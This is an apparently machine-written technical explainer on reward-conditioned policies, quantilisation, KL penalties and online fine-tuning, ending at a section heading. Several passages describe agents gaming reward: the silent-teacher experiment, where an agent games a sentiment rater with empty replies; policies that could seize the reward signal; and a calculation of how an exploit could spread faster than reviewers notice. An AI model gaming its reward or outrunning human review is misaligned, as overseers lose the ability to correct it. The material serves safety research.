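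Results are better when a task ends in success or failure and the operator asks only for success. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a model that learns this condition exactly never does worse than the policy that produced the data, though it may barely improve. If two slot machines pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and players choose each equally often, asking for a win raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. Developers can turn a graded return into success or failure by setting a threshold, but then the guarantee covers only the chance of passing it. In the example with actions A and B, a model asked to pass a threshold of 1 would still favour B.

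### Three rules for favouring reward

Write $\pi_0(\tau)$ for the probability that the model of human behaviour gives to a whole trajectory $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ for its reward. Suppose that the agent's choices alone determine the trajectory, as when a language model writes a text. There are three common ways to favour high reward:

| Rule | New probability of $\tau$ | Most it can multiply a probability |
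|---|---|---|
| Request a fixed reward $R$ | $\pi_0(\tau)/P_0(R)$ if $r(\tau)=R$, otherwise 0 | $1/P_0(R)$ |
| Sample from the top fraction $q$ | $\pi_0(\tau)/q$ if $\tau$ is in the top fraction, otherwise 0 | $1/q$ |
| Weight by the exponential of reward | $\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}/Z$ | $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z$ |

$P_0(R)$ is the share of the model's trajectories with reward $R$, $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger $\beta$ makes the exponential rule respond less to reward. The risk of a fixed request depends on how rare the requested reward is. If 5% of trajectories achieve it, requesting it makes each of them 20 times as likely. If only one trajectory in a million achieves it, the model chooses that trajectory every time.

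#### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed sampling from the top fraction, which she called *quantilisation*, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantiliser ranks the trajectories by reward, keeps the best ones until their combined probability is $q$, and samples from these in proportion to their original probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

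To prove the bound, let $T$ be the set it keeps, so that $\pi_0(T) = q$, and let $E$ be any set of trajectories, such as all those that cause a crash. Then

$$\pi_q(E) = \frac{\pi_0(E \cap T)}{\pi_0(T)} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_0(E)}{q}$$

because the part of $E$ inside $T$ can't be more probable than $E$ itself. (If trajectories tie at the cut-off, the quantiliser keeps only part of their probability, and the bound still holds.) The reward function affects which trajectories are in $T$ but not the bound, so even a badly mistaken reward can't make a crash more than $1/q$ times as likely. The same holds for the average amount of harm.

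With $q = 5\%$, an action that humans take once in a million times happens at most once in 50,000. This assumes that $\pi_0$ accurately models human behavior. If $\pi_0$ wrongly gives the action a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is one in 50.

Taylor also proved that no rule does better than quantilisation if all anyone knows about the true costs is that the human policy keeps them low on average. This statement of the theorem comes from *Explained Simply*, a forum discussion of quantilisers, which also suggests sampling $N$ actions and taking the best as an easy approximation. Doing so makes any outcome at most $N$ times as likely, since each sample has only the original chance of being that outcome. The method takes little compute for short texts, but for long tasks the agent would need to predict the rewards of $N$ complete plans without carrying them out. A commenter at Forethought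 says it is an open problem how to train a quantiliser.

#### Exponential weighting and the KL penalty

The exponential rule has no fixed limit, but it is the optimum of a common training objective. The KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the model $\pi_0$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$ is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $\pi$ does something to which $\pi_0$ gives zero probability, and it depends on the order of the two policies. For quantilisation it is $\ln(1/q)$, or about 3 nats when $q$ is 5%.

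Training with a KL penalty maximises $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the exponential rule from the table. Taking the logarithm of its formula gives $r(\tau) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)\big) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The exponential rule is therefore the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as updating a prior, $\pi_0$, with the reward as evidence.

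The next table shows the probability of choosing one unusual trajectory whose scaled reward, $r/\beta$, is 10 or 20 higher than that of all the others.

| Probability under the model | Quantilisation at 5% | Exponential, 10 higher | Exponential, 20 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | at most 0.002% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a thousand | at most 2% | 95.7% | over 99.99% |

Under the exponential rule, an advantage of 20 multiplies a trajectory's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the agent almost always chooses that trajectory even if the model gives it a probability of one in a million. With an advantage of 10, the agent usually avoids a one-in-a-million trajectory. But if the model mistakenly gives that trajectory a probability of one in a thousand, the agent almost always chooses it.

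The rule favours bad behaviour only if it earns more reward than good behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that answers with equal reward keep their original proportions. If a language model produces 99 honest answers for every one that cheats the grader, and all of them get full marks, the ratio stays at 99 to 1 at the optimum.

### Why a learned imitator may not hold the agent back

Developers of language models often use a KL penalty during reward training to keep the model near its starting point, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects omit it. If the starting point were the human policy itself, the penalty would exclude anything humans never do, because the KL divergence would be infinite, but in practice the starting point is a learned model.

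Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this difference can defeat the penalty, because an agent can stay close to a good imitator without staying close to the human. Suppose a human never presses a certain button, the imitator gives pressing it a chance of one in a thousand, and the agent presses it exactly that often. The agent is then at distance zero from the imitator. The imitator also fits the human very well, since $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$, the quantity that cloning minimises, is about 0.001 nats. But $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{human})$ is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the human never does.

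Their main theorem makes the problem more systematic. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the human well. There is a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
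2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant needs only a few more instructions. Call the extra length $\Delta$ bits. Its starting weight is then at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original program.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of human data can change their relative weight.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its probability. The agent can follow this policy at a total KL cost of at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, however long it continues.

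When the reward is imperfect, a policy that earns nearly the maximum may be dangerous, for example because it takes control of the reward signal. According to the theorem, such a policy can have a small KL divergence from the model trained on human data even if the human would never follow it. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

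It is less clear how small the policy's KL divergence would be in practice. The variant has to contain a planning program. If that program took 1,000 bits, the divergence could reach 690 nats. A tight limit over the agent's whole lifetime would exclude that, but a limit of 0.001 nats per token would allow it after about 700,000 tokens.

#### The silent teacher

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had only been pretrained. One copy played a student. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive an automatic sentiment rater scored the student's replies. The agent started from the same model, and the researchers capped its KL divergence from that model at 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

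When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the original model, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student then usually said nothing either, and the rater scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, the original model also assigned a higher probability to more of them, so further silence added almost no divergence. The agent also changed its line spacing, which fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it also shifted toward silence, but less consistently.

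GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model's teaching better than the agent's in 85% of pairs at 10 nats and 89% at 20 nats.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the original model does in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of humans than from that of the model. But they did not count such conversations, and the training text may contain many transcripts with blank lines.

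The experiment supports the claim that an agent can take a one-time penalty for entering a simple pattern and then stay in it with little further penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies are simple in general. The agent's silence was poor teaching, but it wasn't dangerous, and Mixtral is not the ideal Bayesian imitator that the theorem assumes.

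### Can a better penalty solve the problem?

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2021, which asks for help when its leading models disagree. As long as the true model of the human is among them, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{cautious imitator}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{human})$$

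Any limit on the left side then also limits the right side, and actions that the human never takes stay impossible. But nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model, and the penalty could stop the agent from performing much better than a human.

Other researchers doubt that distance from a reference policy is the right thing to limit. *MONA* (2025) points out that this distance is not directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard that action is to supervise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a small KL divergence from the reference model keeps cheating rare only if cheating was already rare in that model.

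The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examines four small grid worlds in which an agent can exploit a flawed reward. For each of ten training runs, it tests whether any penalty weight would rank a truly better policy above both the original safe policy and the exploiting one. In two of the worlds, no weight for a KL penalty did so in any run. A penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the real improvement. These penalties compared how often policies visit each state, not the probabilities of their actions, so the result may not apply exactly to language models.

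### Ordinary steps in an unusual plan

A rule that keeps each action human-like may still allow a plan that no human would follow. Suppose an agent makes 30 payments for a company and can send each one whole or split it in two. Splitting a payment keeps both parts below the amount that triggers an audit. Human bookkeepers split half of all payments, at random, for harmless reasons, so no single split looks odd. An agent that splits all 30 payments avoids every audit, but a human would split all 30 by chance only about one time in a billion.

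If the agent quantilises each payment separately with $q = 50\%$, and splitting earns more reward, it splits every time. If it quantilises the whole sequence with the same $q$, it splits every payment in at most two of a billion sequences. Each split adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence, so a limit of 0.7 nats per payment lets the agent split every payment. All 30 splits add up to 20.8 nats, so a limit of 10 nats on the whole sequence prevents the agent from following this plan every time. Cohen and colleagues likewise advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. In their longer conversations, the agent limited to 20 nats was silent a larger share of the time, although its average divergence per token was lower.

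A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a text has to look normal both token by token and in summary. The commenter expected strange texts with a low KL divergence to have strange summaries, but had not tested this. A penalty towards the true human policy would cover whole plans automatically, but a learned model of that policy may misjudge how rare a plan is even if it predicts single actions well.

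Limits on whole plans also weaken the longer the agent works. If it quantilises each day's work separately at 5%, a two-day plan can become 400 times as likely as it was under the model, and a ten-day plan about ten trillion times as likely.

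## How modelling errors become exploration

A KL penalty or a quantile limits how far an agent moves from its model of human behaviour, but mistakes in that model also produce behaviour that no human showed. The agent keeps repeating such a mistake during the offline phase, when its data is fixed. In the online phase, when it trains on its own behaviour, the same mistake can lead it to a better way to do the task or a way to cheat at it.

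### Deliberate and accidental exploration

An agent explores when it takes actions whose results it cannot determine from its data, and can then learn from those results. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) describes the usual trade-off, in which trying poorly understood actions may improve later performance, but the agent meanwhile gives up the reward it could have earned by doing what already works.

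Exploration is *deliberate* if a rule in the algorithm favours actions because the agent knows little about them. Many such rules add a bonus to the estimated value of unfamiliar actions and shrink it as the agent learns more. Exploration is *accidental* if the agent tries something new only because its model is wrong or because it picks actions at random. Engineers sometimes add randomness deliberately to make an agent explore, for example by having it act at random in 1% of steps, but the agent still picks those actions without regard to how much it knows about them.

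An error becomes exploration only if four things happen:

1. The agent does something that its data do not contain.
2. It survives, or a fresh copy can carry on in its place.
3. Something records the action and its result.
4. Training uses that record to change the policy.

The comma.ai policy trained only on logged driving met the first three conditions when it failed to re-centre the car in a simulator. It didn't learn from those failures because nobody trained it on them.

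Survival also affects what the agent learns. Suppose a shortcut saves a delivery robot a minute but destroys the robot, along with its recordings, one time in ten. In the surviving data, the shortcut always saves a minute, so training on that data will favour it.

### Feedback from the world

An agent can't improve just by imitating itself. If a model $\pi_\theta$ generates samples $x$ and then trains to make them more probable, the average update is zero:

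$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = \sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_x \pi_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and these changes cancel over the model's own samples. A model that turns left 70% of the time produces, on average, a dataset with 70% left turns. A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a 2022 forum post by Sam Marks, made this point and added that the improvement has to come from access to the environment.

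Behaviour that stays the same only on average can still drift, but drift tends to remove behaviours. An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and if it doesn't appear, a model that fits those samples exactly will never take it again.

Retraining changes behaviour systematically once something outside the model selects among the samples. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied image generators whose users pick a favourite from several candidates, after which the next model trains on the favourites. If there are very many candidates and $r(x)$ measures how much people like image $x$, one round gives

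$$p_{t+1}(x) \;\propto\; p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

After $t$ rounds, selection has multiplied the original probability of $x$ by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, up to a constant. A KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$ gives the same result, so each round of selection has the same effect as weakening the penalty. With only $K$ candidates, one round can multiply a probability by at most $K$.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the process converges to the best-liked images among those to which the first model gave nonzero probability. Selection can make a rare behaviour common only if something else produces it first.

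### Three sources of novelty

*Imperfect imitation* produces consistent novelty, because a network makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same state. In the earlier driving example, a heading error of 0.2 degrees carried the car a metre off its line within twelve seconds. If the error instead changed at random ten times a second but stayed about that size, the errors would mostly cancel, and the car would typically end up about 10 centimetres off. A systematic error therefore takes an agent further into unfamiliar states than random noise of the same size.

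Random sampling produces novelty even if the model imitates people perfectly. If a task has 50 steps and people choose evenly between two actions at each, there are about $10^{15}$ possible sequences, so nearly every sequence the model produces will be absent from the log. But the people in the log could have produced any of these sequences themselves.

Overestimated values lead an agent to try actions it hasn't tried before. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that extrapolation error, which is very harmful when learning from a fixed log, may help an agent that can act, and *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes the result as optimistic exploration.

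An agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimated value corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Suppose a familiar action is worth 3, and the agent estimates an untried one at 5 when its true value is 1. If each attempt moves the estimate 30% of the way to the observed result, the estimate falls to 3.8 and then to 2.96, so the agent goes back to the familiar action after two attempts. But if the untried action is worth 6 and the agent estimates it at 2, the agent never tries it and the estimate stays at 2.

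Nobody designed these errors, so they can't be relied on to produce useful exploration. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) notes that it is unknown how a network will value novel actions, and deliberately adds optimism based on how often the agent has tried each action.

Errors in an agent's value estimates can cause enough accidental exploration to train it. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changes while an agent learns Atari games. In one standard agent, a single update computed from 32 recorded steps changed that action in about 9% of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

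They then ran the agent in four ways to see whether these changes served as exploration:

- With the usual 1% of random actions, it learned normally.
- Without random actions, it often did just as well.
- With random actions, but with the policy that chose its actions held fixed for 120,000 frames at a time, it sometimes did worse.
- With neither random actions nor rapid changes, its performance collapsed in most games.

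All four versions of the agent acted randomly for the first 2% of training, but after that, shifting errors in their value estimates were often enough to keep them trying different things. The policy changed much more than exploration required, since refreshing the acting policy only about every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit. The extra change may do harm, and *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats these changes as a problem to reduce. It is unclear whether imitators behave this way, because Schaul and colleagues found no such large changes in a preliminary test on a supervised digit classifier.

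### The Online Decision Transformer

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, extended the return-conditioned Decision Transformer so that it could learn from its own attempts:

1. The model trains on the log, but predicts a range of actions rather than a single one.
2. A buffer starts out with the log's highest-return trajectories, 1,000 of them in the locomotion tasks.
3. The operator asks for twice an expert's return, and the model completes one trajectory with randomly sampled actions.
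4. The new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the buffer. Its label is the return the model actually got, not the one the operator requested.
5. The model trains on the buffer for 300 updates, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

Relabelling replaces the reward each run aimed for with the reward it got, so a run that aimed for 7,200 and got 900 becomes a correct example of how to get 900. Without relabelling, the model would learn that such behaviour earns 7,200. In a test on the Hopper robot, a model trained without relabelling soon stopped improving.

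#### The entropy requirement

Training on the buffer is still imitation, which would tend to make the policy more and more certain. The method therefore sets a floor under the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its choices are:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}\mid \mathbf{s},\mathbf{g})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(\pi_\theta) \ge h_{\min}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are the actions, states and remaining returns in a stretch of 20 steps, and $H$ is the average entropy over that stretch. For Hopper, which has three joints, the floor was −3, or −1 per joint. The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. A bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so a floor of −1 per joint corresponds to $\sigma \approx 0.09$ on a scale from −1 to 1.

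Averaging over 20 steps lets the policy be precise at the steps that need it. For example, it can use a standard deviation of 0.03 for half the steps if it uses about 0.26 for the others. *OnDeFog* (2026), which builds on the method, describes this as exploring at the steps where variation does little harm.

#### Results

The table gives average scores before and after 200,000 steps of online experience, on the scale where an expert scores 100. IQL is the value-learning method described earlier, in a version that keeps learning online.

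| Dataset | Online Decision Transformer, before | After | IQL, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, data from a mediocre policy | 67.0 | 97.5 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| Average of eight locomotion datasets | 69.4 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| Small maze | 53.1 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| Small maze, more diverse data | 50.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 56.8 |

The Online Decision Transformer gained more than IQL, but it started lower and mostly caught up. More than 60% of its total locomotion gain came from the Hopper dataset in the first row. Its scores on the other seven datasets rose by an average of 2.7 points.

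Online training also narrowed the model's range of behaviour. Before online training, asking for a lower return reliably produced one. Afterwards, the return hardly depended on the request unless the request was very low or extremely high, so an operator could no longer get the earlier, more modest behaviour back by asking for less. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had settled on something close to a single policy.

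The locomotion data came from partly trained policies, not people. Luo and Zhu (*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, 2026) tested the method on three robot-hand tasks, using small human demonstration sets of 4,800 to about 11,000 steps each.

| Task | Before online training | Online Decision Transformer | Training directly on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 33.1 | 19.8 | 85.1 |
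| Opening a door | 3.3 | 8.8 | 89.3 |
| Hammering a nail | 1.1 | 0.9 | 132.6 |

Their own method, in the last column, starts several short attempts from the same state and makes the better ones more likely. The comparison is uneven, because this method used several to tens of times as much interaction as the Online Decision Transformer and needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Still, all these agents started from imperfect models of human data and acted with some randomness, and they differed greatly in how training used the results.

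*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) shows the difficulty in a task with one decision. The agent picks a number $a$ between −1 and 1, and the reward is $(a+1)^2$ if $a$ is at most 0 and $1-2a$ otherwise. The best choice is 0, which gives a reward of 1, but the data contain only choices near the two ends, where rewards are low. A method that learns values soon learns that the reward rises as $a$ increases from −1, and follows the slope to the peak. The Online Decision Transformer never found the peak. It learns which action goes with a given return, but its data contain no actions with high returns, so its failed attempts don't indicate which way to move.

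### Does a worse model explore more?

In his 2022 post, Marks discussed this kind of agent when it starts from a human log. He argued that the better the model fits the human data, the more safely it should behave, because it rarely does anything a human wouldn't. Modelling errors make it try new things more often, which would make it less safe but also broaden exploration in the online phase and plausibly speed up progress beyond human ability.

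Some support comes from an appendix to *Online Decision Transformer*, where Zheng and colleagues write that pretraining until the model converged might hurt exploration. They pretrained for only 5,000 to 10,000 updates before online training, compared with 100,000 for models that would stay offline. They give no measurements to support this, though, and a briefly trained network may also be easier to change for other reasons.

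More novelty doesn't always mean more progress. An agent that starts out acting mostly at random can improve less than one that can already partly do the task. After Luo and Zhu pretrained the Online Decision Transformer on data from an untrained policy, its average score rose only from 12.7 to 20.1. After pretraining on data from partly trained policies, it rose from 59.9 to 85.1. This is only indirect evidence against the claim about speed, because the agents that improved less had worse data rather than a worse model of the same data.

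Marks also described the minimum-entropy requirement as a way of forcing the model to imitate imperfectly, and asked whether its natural imperfections might be enough. The evidence is mixed. In the Hopper run that Zheng and colleagues plot in detail, the policy's entropy stayed above the minimum anyway, and the weight on the requirement fell to zero. In other runs the requirement was active. Zheng and colleagues also tested a version that always took its single predicted action, so its novelty came from modelling error rather than sampling. Its performance improved at first, then declined and became erratic, but this version also used a different loss, which may explain part of the decline.

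### Mistaken beliefs or trembling hands

Marks expected the model's new behaviour to resemble human behaviour. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, he suggested, a model of human play might slightly misjudge angles or which actions bring high reward. It would look like a person with slightly different beliefs about the world, so its exploration would be more predictable than that of an agent that starts from random behaviour.

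Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, disagreed in the discussion under the post. He wrote that people explore by forming a hypothesis and pursuing it over many steps, while an imitator's errors are more like trembling hands that disturb one step. Asking for a high reward makes this worse, he added, because the model then copies people who already knew what they were doing and had little reason to explore. The only exploration left is accidental and comes from the model's own errors.

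The trembling-hand picture fits random sampling well, but it fits modelling errors less well because they repeat in similar states and can carry an agent a long way in one direction. Even consistent errors can be unlike a human's. The Manhattan model that lost track of its position resembled a traveller who is mistaken about where they are, but its routes also implied impossible streets that no slightly misinformed person would believe in.

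Branwen was right that exploration caused by modelling errors isn't inquiry, because the agent is acting on a mistaken belief rather than noticing what it doesn't know and looking for evidence. Branwen suggested that a large enough model might learn to inquire from human text, which contains many examples of people asking questions and thinking aloud. Developers could also label training data by how fast the learner was, then ask the model for the behaviour of a fast learner who is still doing badly. Marks liked the idea, but neither of them tested it.

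### Can one discovery change behaviour at once?

An *exploit* is a trick that earns high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Marks argued that an agent which stumbled on one would not adopt it straight away. The exploit would still be rare in the agent's data, so a model of that data would rarely repeat it. The exploit would become normal only after many more episodes, which would give people time to step in.

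Branwen thought that finding an exploit once could be enough to change a model's behaviour, because the model learns how the environment works and not just a set of habits. He compared this to a mouse in a maze where the food has moved. A mouse that relies on habit needs many trips to adjust, but one that knows the maze goes to the new place after finding food there once. An agent trained on language might not need to find the exploit itself, since someone could describe it to the agent.

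Marks had proposed asking for a reward in the top 5% of those seen so far, which is a form of quantilisation. Branwen replied that the exploit would change the model's estimate of what the top 5% is. Suppose rewards have followed a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so that the top 5% begins near 125, and then one episode earns 10,000. It would be sensible to infer that the bell curve was wrong and that much higher rewards are possible. A model that updated its estimate this way would aim for 10,000 from then on.

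Marks answered that this misdescribes the Online Decision Transformer in two ways. First, the agent keeps a buffer of past episodes, and in his proposal a program would compute the target reward from that buffer, so the model's beliefs about possible rewards would not affect the target. Second, the model learns to imitate past episodes that obtained the requested reward, rather than to seek that reward. If 499 of the 500 best episodes are ordinary and one uses an exploit, a model that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 very badly, and training would correct it.

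Marks described the algorithm's buffer and training objective correctly. But his proposal differs from the published method, in which the operator asks for a fixed return of twice the expert's. Normally no episode in the buffer has a return that high. If an exploit earned about that much, it would be the only example of such a return, and an exact model of the buffer would repeat it every time. Branwen's prediction of an immediate change would then be correct without the model planning anything.

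### How fast an exploit could spread

Neither Marks nor Branwen worked out how long the change would take under Marks's proposal. The calculation here is this reference's own.

If one episode in a buffer of 10,000 contains an exploit and ranks in the top 5%, a model that exactly imitates those top 500 episodes uses the exploit in 0.2% of new episodes. If 10,000 new episodes then replace the whole buffer, about 20 of them contain the exploit. All 20 rank in the top 500, so after the next retraining the model uses the exploit 4% of the time. The following buffer has about 400 episodes with the exploit, which make up 80% of the top 500. The buffer after that has about 8,000, more than enough to fill the top 500.

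Marks suggested reserving a fixed share of the buffer, such as half, for human data. With half reserved, the model adds only 5,000 new episodes per round, so its 0.2% exploit rate produces 10 exploits instead of 20.

| Retraining | Use of the exploit, all episodes replaced | Use of the exploit, half the buffer kept human |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Second | 4% | 2% |
| Third | 80% | 20% |
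| Fourth | 100% | 100% |

If $p$ is the exploit's current share of the model's behaviour, $f$ the share of the buffer that the model produces, and $q$ the top fraction that it imitates, then its next share is

$$p' = \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{f\,p}{q}\Big)$$

With $q = 5\%$, each round multiplies the exploit's share by 20 if $f = 1$ and by 10 if $f = \tfrac12$. Human data delay the change but would not prevent it unless the model's own episodes made up no more than 5% of the buffer, which would leave the model little to learn from.

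The human half gives so little protection because selection happens after the mixing. Once exploits have filled the top 5%, ordinary human episodes don't reach it, so they stop affecting what the model does when asked for a top result. In one setting that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, unfiltered real data enter training at every round, and the model then stays within a bounded KL divergence of its reference. If half of the examples that the model imitated were unfiltered human episodes, the exploit's share could never pass 50%, but half of the agent's behaviour would stay at the ordinary human level.

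The numbers support Marks's claim that one discovery need not change behaviour at once, but people would have little time to notice the exploit. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 random episodes in each round and recognises the exploit on sight. When the exploit appears in 0.2% of episodes, the reviewer has an 18% chance of seeing it. At 4% the chance is 98%, but the next retraining will raise the exploit's share to 80%.

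#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the exploit always ranks in the top 5%, that the human data contain no exploits and that nobody intervenes. It also makes two assumptions about training that may not hold in real systems.

One is that each round replaces all of the model's own episodes at once. The Online Decision Transformer replaces one at a time and retrains after each, so every new exploit immediately raises the chance of the next. If the buffer holds $n$ exploits and each retraining is exact, the next episode contains one with probability $n/500$. The expected number of episodes until exploits fill the top 500 is then

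$$500\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac1{499}\right) \approx 3{,}400$$

The change would be complete before the model had replaced half of the buffer. Keeping human data in the other half would not delay it, because the chance $n/500$ stays the same.

The other assumption is that the model imitates the top 500 exactly. Training strongly penalises a model that uses the exploit every time, but it hardly distinguishes between low rates. Using the exploit in 2% of episodes instead of 0.2% would increase the model's loss by only about 0.014 nats per episode, but would put it a full round ahead in the half-human column. The model could just as easily fail to learn the exploit, since one episode among 500 has little weight. By Branwen's argument, a model that generalises well may generalise from one striking success to many similar situations, and the loss would do little to prevent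 this at first. Measuring the size of this effect requires observing how exploits spread in real training runs.

The choice of target also affects whether the model picks up the exploit. A fixed request for an ordinary reward would exclude the exploit, because the exploit's reward doesn't match the request. Weighting episodes by the exponential of their reward could make the exploit dominate after a single round. Marks preferred the percentile target as a compromise between these, but it may reduce performance. Zheng and colleagues found that a fixed request for twice the expert's return worked better than targets based on percentiles of the returns in the buffer, and that higher percentiles worked better than lower ones.

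## What happens when learning resumes

Agents that start to learn from their own experience after offline training often get worse at first. Many later recover and surpass their starting level, but on a physical robot the early failures take time and can break things.

### Why performance drops at first

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied the performance drop in CQL, the method that lowers the estimated value of actions the log doesn't support. In a simulated task of putting a ball in a bowl, CQL reached about half the maximum score after offline training. Its success rate fell when online training began and recovered only as its value estimates rose to their true scale.

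Low value estimates do little harm while the agent learns only from the log, because the policy depends only on how actions compare with each other, but they do harm once the agent starts learning from real results. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 10 but CQL estimates it at 2. If the agent tries another action worth 4, the estimate for that action moves towards 4. Once it passes 2, training shifts the policy to the worse action. The mistake lasts until the agent has tried the usual action often enough to correct its estimate too.

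Cal-QL puts a floor under the estimates. Let $V_\mu(s)$ be the return that the policy in the log went on to get from state $s$. Cal-QL changes one term of the CQL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V_\mu(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Once $Q(s,a)$ falls below $V_\mu(s)$, the maximum no longer depends on it, so the first term stops pushing it down. If the logged policy averaged 6 from the state in the example, the usual action's estimate would stay near 6 or above, and an action worth 4 would no longer look better.

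The table gives average scores out of 100 on 11 simulated tasks. Regret is the average shortfall from the best possible score during online training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Before online training | After | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, with the penalty removed online | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

The difference between CQL and Cal-QL was largest on a task with human data, in which a simulated hand learned to turn a pen from 25 human demonstrations and some attempts by a policy trained to imitate them. During online training, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. CQL also collapsed in a maze when its log came from a controller that always made the same trip, but it did as well as Cal-QL when the log was varied. Logs of skilled people are probably closer to the repeated-trip log,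 because skilled people seldom stray.

IQL, which never evaluates unrecorded actions, has a different weakness in that it may not explore beyond the logged data. Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, gave it demonstrations that reached a goal by going over a wall, although a better route ran under it. During online training, IQL never left the region the demonstrations covered. A bonus for unfamiliar states made it find routes under the wall but also led it away from the task. They therefore used the bonus to explore with one policy, then trained a second, cautious policy on all the data using only the task's reward. Across their tests, this raised average performance by 26% for IQL and 14% for Cal-QL.

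### Policies that suit only their own training method

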